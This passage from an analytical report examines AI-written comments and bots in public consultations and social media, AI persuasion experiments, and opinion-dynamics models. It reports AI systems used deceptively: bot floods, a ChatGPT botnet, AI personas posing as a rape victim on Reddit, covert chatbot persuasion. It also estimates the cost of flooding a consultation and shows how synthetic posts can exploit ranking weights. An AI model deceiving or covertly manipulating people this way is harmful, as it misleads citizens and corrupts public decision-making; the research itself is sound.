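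Campaigners had made it easier to submit responses in bulk long before language models. In the UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns, in which supporters typically sign a prepared text. Signing takes seconds, but each response still requires a person, and officials can see that the texts match and count them separately. A language model removes both limits because it can produce responses without signatories and word each one differently as easily as it can repeat one.

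### Flooded consultations

In the best-documented flooding of a public consultation, automated bots sent most of the responses, and they did not need a language model. In late 2023 the UK government consulted the public on raising the age for buying tobacco and restricting vapes. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses, of which the government classed 90,835 as the work of bots. Officials identified these because the data did not fit the path a person would take through the form. Many were duplicates, sent in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses.

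The public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the case in the journal *Tobacco Control*. In *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the University of Bath says that almost all the automated responses addressed the single question about disposable vapes and opposed restrictions. According to *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), by the small news site Bot Mutiny, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions if officials had counted every response, whereas 79.6% of the responses they accepted were in favour.

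Maani and Gilmore could not check the government's classification because the health department did not disclose its detection methods, refused two broader requests for data, and released only a summary table and a file of response content. They think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign, but they could not identify who was behind it. They do not say what technology produced the responses, although the *Guardian* attributed them to AI bots. According to Bot Mutiny, every flagged response contained only ticked boxes, and a simple script can tick boxes. The case is strong evidence that volume can mislead, but it provides no evidence about AI-written arguments.

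A more careful operator could do much better today. The form had 27 optional text boxes of up to 300 words each. Filling all of them takes about 11,000 tokens, so 90,835 complete responses would cost about $1,000 at $1 per million output tokens. The government used software to group individuals' written answers by similar wording, and officials then reviewed samples from each group. Fake answers with plausible, varied wording could therefore have affected the government's understanding of the public's reasons, as well as the percentages.

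Maani and Gilmore say this is apparently the first documented large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. An American case seems to be older. *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products*, in the Washington Examiner, reports a claim by the group Regulator Watch that one bot sent the US Food and Drug Administration at least 255,000 anti-vaping comments in four days, until technical staff isolated four internet addresses. Whether the British case is the first documented one depends on whether a watchdog's report counts as documentation.

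A 2026 dispute about EU tobacco rules is harder to classify. Eunews (2026) reported that customers in Philip Morris shops could scan a code to reach a website with dozens of talking points, most of them against stricter rules, and that AI tools helped people write their responses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, lists Dutch coverage of "hundreds" of fake citizen responses, along with the company's denial that it rigged the process. The anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac, in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, says the rate of AI-generated responses in France was high. A writer in The Critic objects that some of the evidence rests on phrases such as "harm reduction", which people in public health have used for decades.

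The objection is good because shared vocabulary cannot show who or what wrote a response. But the two camps may also be counting different things. A customer who scans the code, picks a few talking points and sends the result is a real person who may sincerely oppose the rules. The response is reasonable evidence of which side the customer is on, but weak evidence of how much they care. Officials would lose real opinions if they deleted all such responses, but they would overstate how strongly people feel if they counted them as letters.

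### The amount of AI-written discussion

Unlike consultations, comment sections have no fixed number of responses and no official who inspects them. The largest recent investigation of them, Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate* (July 2026), found a great deal of coordination but did not measure AI use. Journalists at European public broadcasters analysed at least 17.5 million comments on their own channels, mostly on Instagram, from April 2025 to March 2026. They looked for groups of accounts that posted the same text, used the same hashtags or commented within moments of each other. Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other topic.

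Rival networks were sometimes active under the same posts. The largest supported the Iranian opposition and its figurehead Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah. Most of the broadcasters that found it judged that most of its accounts probably belonged to real members of the Iranian diaspora. Many accounts used near-identical texts that had probably circulated in messaging apps, and one broadcaster also found a group of accounts that were more clearly automated. On the other side, more than 200 accounts posted the same sentence in support of the Iranian government on 24 January, over 190 of them within one minute.

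The biggest network produced tens of thousands of comments, well under 1% of 17.5 million. But the share under a single post could be very large. For example, 153 of the 414 comments (37%) under one post by the German news programme ZDFheute carried an identical call to violence. A platform-wide average is therefore a poor guide to what readers of a particular thread saw.

The journalists gave no figure for AI-written comments, and most of what they describe is copied text, which requires no AI. Their method also favours finding copied text, because a network whose members each post a different comment at irregular intervals would leave few of the traces they searched for. The investigation therefore cannot show that AI-written comments were rare. It also missed some comments that moderation systems had blocked before publication, so the amount of manipulation may have been higher.

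Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, searched directly for AI-written text. He planted messages written by GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, in real streams of posts and compared several detectors. The best was based on RoBERTa, an older language model often used to classify text. He then grouped the detector's results by user, time and topic so that a campaign would show up as a cluster. In social media data from the 2024 US presidential election, the method showed increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

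The grouping matters because a detector applied to single posts makes too many mistakes when AI text is uncommon. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are AI-written, and a detector catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the 980 human ones. Of the 67 posts it flags, 49 are false alarms. False alarms should be scattered across users and topics, while a campaign's posts should cluster. Even a correct detection does not show that the voice is synthetic, since many people use AI to polish posts that express their own views. A rising share of AI text could reflect more campaigns, more people using writing assistants, or both.

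Detectors that judge one post at a time had already failed in an early real case. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University summarises a 2023 paper by Yang and Menczer about more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. The accounts promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites, and replied to and reposted one another. The best text classifiers of the time could not distinguish them from human accounts, but their coordination revealed that they were fake.

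Much larger numbers come from companies that sell protection against bots. The security firm Imperva estimated that automated programs made up 51% of all web traffic in 2024. That figure counts requests to websites, including those from search engines and price-comparison tools, so it is not the share of comments that bots write. These companies also benefit when the problem looks big. Campaign groups have trouble defining bots too. Global Witness counted 150 million views of posts by bot-like accounts on X before the 2024 UK election. It selected accounts that showed at least three warning signs, including near-constant posting, and then manually removed those that seemed to be run by a real person. The sample may still have included some very active humans, and it would have missed any bots that posted less often.

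AI-written campaigns exist and have probably become more common, but no one has a trustworthy estimate of their share of online discussion. Schroeder and colleagues see no clear evidence that fully autonomous networks of AI accounts are running influence operations at scale, and expect operations that combine human planners with AI writers to come first. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) gives examples of that combination, including Iranian state propagandists who used the AI model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. She adds that AI can raise the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

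### The synthetic share of a feed

A comment that nobody sees cannot change anyone's opinion. Suppose $S$ synthetic posts and $H$ human posts compete for places in people's feeds, and the platform shows a synthetic post $r$ times as often as a human one. If an average human post gets one view, the human posts get $H$ views and the synthetic ones get $rS$, so the synthetic share of what people see is

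$$\frac{rS}{rS+H}$$

If a platform has nine synthetic posts for every human one and shows both kinds equally often ($r=1$), synthetic posts get 90% of views. If it shows each synthetic post a twentieth as often as a human one ($r=0.05$), the nine synthetic posts together get 0.45 views for every human view, and their share falls to 0.45/1.45, or 31%.

| Synthetic posts per human post | r = 3 | r = 1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.01 |
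|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 | 96% | 90% | 64% | 31% | 8% |
| 99 | 99.7% | 99% | 95% | 83% | 50% |

Only the product $rS$ matters, so an operator who posts ten times as much cancels out a tenfold reduction in $r$. If there are nine synthetic posts per human post, a platform has to show each synthetic post about 1/80 as often as a human post to keep the synthetic share at 10%. If there are 99, it has to show each about 1/900 as often.

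The UK consultation fits the same formula, with the health department acting as the platform. Without filtering, bot responses would have made up 76% of those counted. The department excluded every response it had flagged, which set $r$ to zero for those responses regardless of how many there were.

The synthetic share of the feed also differs from the synthetic share $b$ in the opinion models, which is the fraction of all social influence on a person that comes from synthetic voices. People also hear from family, colleagues and television. If the feed supplies 30% of the influence on someone, and 31% of the feed is synthetic, then $b$ is about 0.09. Even this assumes that the reader gives a stranger's post as much weight as a friend's.

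### The Russian operation of 2016

Researchers have measured exposure most carefully for an operation that used human writers. Before the 2016 presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users repeatedly during the campaign and, with their permission, linked their answers to the posts that had appeared in their feeds.

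They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts. On average, a user in that 1% had over 200 times as many exposures as a user in the other 99%. Exposure was greatest among strong Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, users could have seen an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

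The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting behaviour. This is good evidence that the Twitter operation did not swing many votes, but weaker evidence about how persuasive such posts are, because most people saw almost none of them and many of those who saw a lot already held the views the accounts promoted. The result is compatible with averaging models, in which a speaker has no effect on a listener who already agrees and little effect on one who rarely hears them. The study was also observational, and the researchers could measure only whether a post could have appeared in someone's feed, not whether the person read it.

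In 2016 a Twitter user mainly saw posts that the accounts they followed had written or shared, so a fake account needed followers or reposts to reach people. By 2023, according to the company, about half of the posts in its main feed came from accounts the user did not follow. A new synthetic account can now reach strangers on its first day if the ranking system predicts they will respond to its posts.

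### Ranking and the value of r

Platforms that rank posts for engagement estimate how likely each user is to like, share or answer a post, and put the highest-scoring posts at the top. Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a predicted reply 13.5, and a predicted reply that the post's author would engage with had a weight of 75. The weights will have changed since, but they illustrate how engagement ranking can raise $r$. Human authors get tired of answering strangers, but a synthetic author can answer each reply within seconds for a fraction of a cent, so its posts can benefit from the largest of these weights. Its operator can also have other synthetic accounts reply, as the ChatGPT accounts on Twitter did for one another.

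A post's content also affects how many people see it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, although users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Operators can write whatever kind of post the ranking favours. Comments that contradict the reader are a promising option because they tend to draw replies.

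Cheap production also lets an operator learn what works by trial and error, with far more attempts than someone who writes each post by hand. Suppose 99% of an operator's posts get a hundredth of the views of an average human post, but the other 1% get 20 times the views of an average human post. The average $r$ is then about 0.21, and the rare successes account for nearly all of it. If the operator can recognise those successes and produce more posts like them, $r$ rises.

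Some parts of the same ranking systems lower $r$. In Twitter's published weights, a predicted report counted for −369, enough to outweigh 27 predicted replies. Ranking systems also have little basis for promoting new accounts with no history of engagement. So on the same platform, $r$ can be above 1 for a skilful campaign and close to zero for crude spam.

Platforms can reduce exposure on purpose, judging by how they have treated unreliable news. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the usual feed, so the ranking must have been reducing it. Part of the difference came from temporary emergency changes that Meta,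 which owns both platforms, made around the election. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that those changes cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by about a quarter (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024).

Platforms can demote a news site by its address, but they have to recognise a synthetic post before they can demote it. If a platform hides every synthetic post that it detects and treats the rest like human ones, then $r$ is the fraction that it misses. Detecting 95% gives $r=0.05$, which still leaves a feed 31% synthetic when there are nine synthetic posts for every human one. Wrongly hiding 5% of human posts as well would raise that to 32% and silence some real people. Since an undetected account can easily post more, platforms also have reason to limit how often new accounts may post. Such a limit reduces $S$ instead of $r$, and it does not require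 deciding who wrote the text.

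## How far comments and AI speakers move a person

Once a post has reached someone, an opinion-dynamics model needs to know how far it moves them. Under the averaging rule, that move is the influence weight times the gap in opinion, so an experiment that measures the move can supply the weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{shift}}{\text{distance between listener and speaker}}$$

Suppose a resident rates the car ban at 30 out of 100, reads a reply that argues wholeheartedly for it, and then rates it at 33.5. If the reply's position is 100, the resident started 70 points away from it and moved 3.5 points closer, so the weight is 3.5/70, or 0.05.

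The shift should be measured as the difference from a control group that saw nothing relevant, because answers vary even without influence. The distance usually has to be assumed, because researchers rarely report where a text stands on the scale. Placing an advocate at the end of the scale makes the distance as large as possible, which gives a lower bound on the weight. If the reply above actually stood at 80, the weight would be 0.07. When researchers report a shift in standard deviations, the distance has to be in standard deviations too.

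### Comments under a Facebook post

In *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to measure the effect of comments. They first advertised its posts to about 131,000 Facebook users to collect real comments. Most reactions, such as likes, were supportive, but most comments were not. Even in strongly Democratic areas, about 55% of comments leaned conservative.

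In March and April 2025 they showed posts about environmental justice to 1,054,015 other users, randomly divided into four groups. One group saw posts with no visible comments. The others saw posts with two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Software hid every new comment immediately, so the comment sections stayed as designed.

| Outcome | Rate with no comments | Supportive | Mixed | Opposing |
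|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the post to see comments | 0.254% | +19% | +19% | +19% |
| Clicked the link | 0.228% | +1% | +5% | +15% |
| Reacted, commented or shared | 0.020% | −15% | +10% | +45% |
| Any engagement | 0.485% | +10% | +13% | +18% |

Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by roughly 45%, to about 77 interactions instead of 53 in groups of about 264,000 people. The exact percentage is uncertain because these counts are so small. Most of the extra interactions supported the original post, which suggests that the opposing comments prompted its supporters to respond. The effects were concentrated among men and in conservative areas.

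Mixed comments drew people into the post as well as any other kind, and raised total engagement by 13%. Their effects on link clicks and on reactions, comments and shares were too small to distinguish from zero.

Facebook's data do not include opinions, so Donati and Song ran a companion experiment on Prolific, a paid-study website. They recruited 5,077 eligible people and analysed the 3,868 who passed an attention check and finished. Each participant saw three posts, all with no comments, all with two supportive comments or all with two opposing comments. Opposing comments moved an index of racial attitudes by 0.13 standard deviations away from the organisation's position. Participants could also pledge part of a possible lottery prize to the organisation. Among those who saw no comments, 73% pledged, and opposing comments cut that share by 5.5 percentage points. Supportive comments had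 no significant effect on either outcome.

Donati and Song left the mixed condition out of this experiment to gain statistical power, because its effects on Facebook had fallen between those of the other two. The experiment therefore did not measure how two-sided threads of synthetic comments affect attitudes. A result in between is a fair guess, but engagement is a poor guide to opinion in this study, where the comments that attracted the most interaction also lost the most support.

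The fall in donations gives an influence weight, which is the fraction of the distance to the commenters' position that readers moved. If the opposing comments stand for giving nothing, the control group's 73% is 73 points away, so the 5.5-point fall gives the six comments a combined weight of 5.5/73, or 0.075. If each comment moved readers by the same fraction of the remaining distance, each had a weight of about 0.013. The attitude index gives a similar total of 0.065 if the commenters stood two standard deviations from the average reader.

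The averaging rule fits the details less well. It predicts that opposing comments move Democrats further than Republicans, since Democrats start further away. Donations fell by 6.9% among Democrats and 13.3% among Republicans, although Donati and Song found little evidence overall that the groups differed. Averaging also predicts that supportive comments win over some conservatives, but they did not noticeably do so. The post already argued for the cause, so a supportive comment may have added nothing new.

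The comments changed participants' feelings more than their opinions. Democrats who saw opposing comments reported over one standard deviation more anger and annoyance at the comments than those who saw supportive ones. Opposing comments also made participants less willing to discuss politics with conservatives.

### Comments and the meaning of a post

Comments can also change what readers think a post is saying. The University of Exeter's *Even when people's opinions are hard to change* describes two projects, led by the political scientist Florian Stoeckel, that showed more than 11,000 people social media posts with various comments. One tested sexist posts in Hungary, Italy and Poland, and the other tested misinformation in the UK, Italy and Germany. Attitudes were hard to shift, but comments that explained what was sexist about a post helped readers recognise it as sexist. Comments drafted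 with ChatGPT could do this too. No type of reply, whether it appealed to fairness or empathy or used humour, consistently worked better than the others.

In the misinformation project, corrective comments helped people tell accurate posts from inaccurate ones. But *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* (Stoeckel, Stöckli et al., 2024), an earlier paper on the same three countries, found that corrections lowered the perceived accuracy of real news as well as false news. An AI speaker could therefore make people doubt a true report by "correcting" it, without changing their opinion on the underlying issue. None of the standard models represents this effect, because their messages have a position but no credibility that a third party can alter.

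### One-to-one conversations with AI

The largest effects come from one-on-one conversations in which an AI tries to persuade a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

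AI moved participants 13.9 points further than the control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for randomly chosen members of the public and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, achieved 8.3 points, although they chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. After two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7.

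The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters. The restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

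Comments are usually short, so an AI that writes them loses most of the advantage it has in conversation. It should persuade about as well as a skilled human writing at the same length. A campaign therefore gains from AI mainly by producing many comments at low cost.

A separate experiment tested whether the effect extends to giving money. AI persuaded people to give an average of 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group gave. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence.

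Earlier work gives a rough idea of how much of this depends on conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that its average shift was about 10 points and that conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single static message. That would put one static message at about 7 points. Argyle (2025) found a smaller difference; neither interaction nor tailoring to the individual added much to a single generic message. The messages in these studies are full arguments that participants have agreed to read, so they are closer to a leaflet than to a passing comment.

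Persuasiveness also varies by AI model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

### The direction of persuasion

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Their belief rose or fell substantially depending on which side the AI was told to argue, and arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more persuasive. The AI was much less persuasive in favor of conspiracies when told to provide only accurate information, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused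 to argue for them. When participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, arguments against the conspiracy had a large effect on what they wrote, while arguments for it had little.

Persuasion is much weaker when the speaker and listener already agree. In a study of the 2024 US presidential race, described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris supporters who talked for about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. Chatbots that backed the participant's own candidate had little effect. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations challenging people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy lowered their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but conversations supporting their views did not raise it.

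Averaging models predict this asymmetry and directional updating does not, because under averaging a person moves only if their opinion differs from the speaker's. But the ceiling of the scale explains part of the result, since people who already gave their own candidate close to 100 points could not have moved much further.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these conversations took place because researchers asked for them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion within ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly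 persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

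Secrecy itself is unlikely to explain the difference. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 9 points when participants were told that the AI's purpose was to persuade them, which was not detectably different from the effect when they were not told. Telling the AI to be concise roughly halved the length of its replies but did not clearly weaken the effect. Only banning it from using facts and counterarguments did. The covert chatbot may therefore have failed because users raised the subject too rarely for it to present much of a case.

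Unlike that chatbot, synthetic comments appear without the reader raising the subject. But they have less room for facts, and the reader can scroll past them.

### The Reddit experiment

One well-known attempt to measure AI persuasion among ordinary users is of little use as evidence. In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had not consented, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

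Their draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to earn a "delta", the mark users give a comment that changed their view. The study did not randomly assign users to human or AI replies, and the forum attracts people who are unusually open to argument. A delta also records only that a view changed, not by how much, so it can't be used to calculate an influence weight.

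### Influence weights from the experiments

The table converts the main results into influence weights. These weights depend on assumed starting positions. In the policy conversations, the average participant is assumed to have started at 50, with the persuader at 100. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, everyone is assumed to have started on the opposite side of the yes-or-no question. In the US election study, the assumed starting point is 10 out of 100.

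| Exposure | Shift | Distance | Influence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six opposing comments (donations) | 5.5 | 73 | 0.075 |
| AI conversation on a policy, straight afterwards | 13.9 | 50 | 0.28 |
| The same with an elite debater | 8.3 | 50 | 0.17 |
| The same with a canvasser | 6.9 | 50 | 0.14 |
| AI conversation on a policy, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Open AI conversation on an economic policy | 21 | 100 | 0.21 |
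| Eight weeks of covert AI persuasion | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| AI conversation about a presidential candidate | 4 | 90 | 0.04 |

The assumed starting points affect the weights but not the overall pattern. If the average participant in the policy conversations had started at 30 instead of 50, the weight for AI would be 0.20 instead of 0.28. The difference between an open conversation and eight weeks of covert persuasion is far larger than this 0.08 change.

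### Reasons for the spread

Differences in attention account for much of the spread in results. The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to AI. Survey experiments mostly measure acceptance, because participants are paid to receive the message. Simon reports the resulting estimate that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is modest given that AI makes the text itself almost free.

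One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections reports that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its AI text messages (Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Even if all of them had gone on to a full conversation with a weight of 0.28, the average weight across all targeted voters would be about 0.005. In the Facebook experiment, about 0.3% of users opened the comments, so a weight of 0.075 among those who read them becomes roughly 0.0002 across everyone who saw the post. However, Facebook hides the comments on advertisements until a user opens them, and a far larger share of readers would see comments on a forum thread or news site that displays them directly.

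Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the midterm results. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversation, because most of the money went on advertisements and too many other things affect an election for a shift of a point or so to be visible. The low response rate is much better evidence because it directly measures the missing step, which is getting people to respond.

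When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from their policy experiments again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effects on donations had also disappeared. The decline fits the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people are pulled back toward an innate opinion, better than DeGroot's, but conversations with other people in the meantime could also have caused it. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

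Paid participants also differ from ordinary users. They agree to take part, lose their payment if they leave, and are excluded if they fail attention checks. Some may also give the answer they think researchers want, but that cannot explain the whole effect, since part of it lasted for months. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their persuaders were all strangers, and that friends may be harder for an AI to outdo.

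### A weight for a single comment

The experiments suggest a weight of about 0.013 to 0.03 for a short comment that someone reads. The lower figure comes from Donati and Song's donation result. The higher one comes from conversations with the length-restricted AI, which moved people about 9.7 points over roughly six messages of 55 words each. At a distance of 50 points, that is a total weight of 0.19, or about 0.03 per message. This is probably too high for a comment in a feed, since each message answered what the participant had just written.

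The weight for a first comment is an upper limit for the hundredth, because later comments repeat earlier arguments and effects fade between exposures. If every comment had a weight of 0.013, someone who read 20 comments a week from one side would move 88% of the way to that side's position in eight weeks. Nothing in the evidence suggests that people change so much. The closest thing to a direct check is the chatbot experiment, in which the total weight was about 0.01 after eight weeks of opportunities to persuade.

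## Speakers who influence others and never change

An influence weight describes a comment's effect on its reader. That reader then talks to other people, so the eventual effect on a population can be much larger. Opinion-dynamics models calculate this eventual effect, and most of them assume that speakers also change their own opinions somewhat. A synthetic voice does not have to, because its operator can instruct it to argue against the car ban for a year and no reply will change the instruction. The simplest case to analyse is when every synthetic voice takes the same side.

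### One fixed speaker in a group that averages

In the three-person DeGroot example, A started at 1, B and C started at 0, and all three ended at 0.25. Suppose A now ignores the others and stays at 1, while B and C keep their old weights.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
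| Long run | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's opinion is always 1, and a quarter of B's new opinion comes from A in every round, so B's opinion keeps rising toward 1. C never hears A, but its opinion follows B's toward 1.

Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove that the same happens in a group of any size if the ordinary members all influence one another, directly or through others, and at least one of them gives the fixed speaker some weight. Earlier work had assumed that every member listens to the fixed speaker. The result also holds if people reveal only yes or no in each round, choosing yes with a probability equal to their current opinion.

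In the voter model too, if all the speakers who never change hold the same opinion, everybody else eventually adopts it. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) explains this by tracing opinions backwards. Each person copied their opinion from somebody, who copied it from somebody else, and given enough time the chain leads back to a speaker who never copied anyone.

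### The time it takes

If everyone starts with the same opinion and gives a fixed speaker the weight $b$, each round closes a fraction $b$ of the remaining distance. After $t$ rounds a fraction $(1-b)^t$ of the distance remains, so the group has covered half of it after

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-b)} \approx \frac{0.69}{b}$$

rounds. With a weight of 1%, that is about 69 rounds, and 90% of the distance takes about 230. With a weight of 0.1%, half the distance takes 693 rounds.

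A round in the model has no set length. Eight weeks of covert chatbot persuasion had a total weight of about 0.01, and at that rate 69 rounds would take more than ten years. By then the town would have held several elections and many of its residents would have moved away.

In theory, a fixed speaker with only one listener can still move the whole group to its position, but far more slowly. Suppose 100 people all influence one another equally and only one of them gives the fixed speaker a weight of 1%. Each round, the group's average then moves about a ten-thousandth of the remaining distance to the speaker's position, so it takes roughly 6,900 rounds to cover half the initial distance.

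People may also become harder to influence, as the Groningen students did after a partner's first message. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) uses a model in which people grow more stubborn over time. Growing stubbornness can leave the group's final opinion unchanged but make it take too long to reach to matter. If the weight people give the fixed speaker is 1% in the first round, half of that in the second, a third of that 1% in the third and so on, the group still converges on the speaker's opinion, but it needs about $10^{30}$ rounds to get halfway there.

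In the voter model, consensus normally takes longer in larger populations, but speakers who never change can shorten the wait. *Bi-layer voter model* (Vega-Oliveros, Grande and colleagues, 2022) adds one-sided bots to a version in which some people are reluctant to switch. The bots eventually won everyone over, and when they were rare, the time this took was roughly inversely proportional to their share of the population. When people were very reluctant to switch, the time depended on their reluctance instead.

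### Innate opinions as an anchor

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people keep returning to an innate opinion, so a fixed speaker can no longer win them over completely. Let $\lambda$ be the weight each person gives to their innate opinion. (The model's formula above used $\lambda_i$ for the person's susceptibility, which is 1 minus this weight.) The remaining $1-\lambda$ goes to what the person hears, of which a share $b$ comes from synthetic voices and $1-b$ from other people. Being in favour counts as 1 and being against as 0, so the fraction $q$ of synthetic voices in favour is also the average opinion they express.

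If everyone hears the same mix, the human part of it has the population's own average, $x$. Once opinions have settled, that average must satisfy

$$x = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)\,[(1-b)\,x + b\,q]$$

where $s$ is the average innate opinion. Moving the terms with $x$ to the left gives $[\lambda + (1-\lambda)b]\,x = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)bq$, and so

$$x = \frac{\lambda s + (1-\lambda)\,b\,q}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,b}$$

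Suppose average support for the car ban is 0.7, people give their innate opinion a weight of 0.2, and synthetic voices, all opposed, supply 30% of what they hear. The numerator is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the denominator is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, so average support falls from 0.70 to 0.32.

Support falls quickly, to 0.53 after one round, 0.44 after two and 0.39 after three. The synthetic voices directly cause all of the first drop. Later drops are larger than the voices could cause alone, because residents also hear one another's lowered opinions. The voices supply only 24% of each person's update but have 55% of the influence on the final average (0.24/0.44).

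The result depends heavily on $\lambda$. This table gives the final average for the same starting support of 0.7, with all synthetic voices opposed.

| Synthetic share | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

If people give no weight to their innate opinions ($\lambda = 0$), any synthetic share $b$ above zero eventually brings support to zero, as in the DeGroot model. If $\lambda = 0.8$, even a 30% share lowers support for the ban by only five points. When all the synthetic voices oppose the ban, the final average is $s/(1+r)$, where $s$ is average innate support and $r = (1-\lambda)b/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, $r$ is four times the synthetic share, and at $\lambda = 0.05$ it is 19 times the share.

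The experiments do not show which column is closest to reality. AI's persuasive effect fades over several months, but this is only weak evidence that $\lambda$ is well above zero. The formula also treats innate opinions as permanent. If what people hear gradually changes those opinions, over years or generations, the population drifts towards the first column.

In this model, one-sided synthetic voices do not polarize residents. Each resident's final opinion is $\lambda$ times their innate opinion plus an amount that is the same for everyone, so the voices shift all opinions equally and the distances between opinions are the same as they would be without the voices.

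### Uneven exposure

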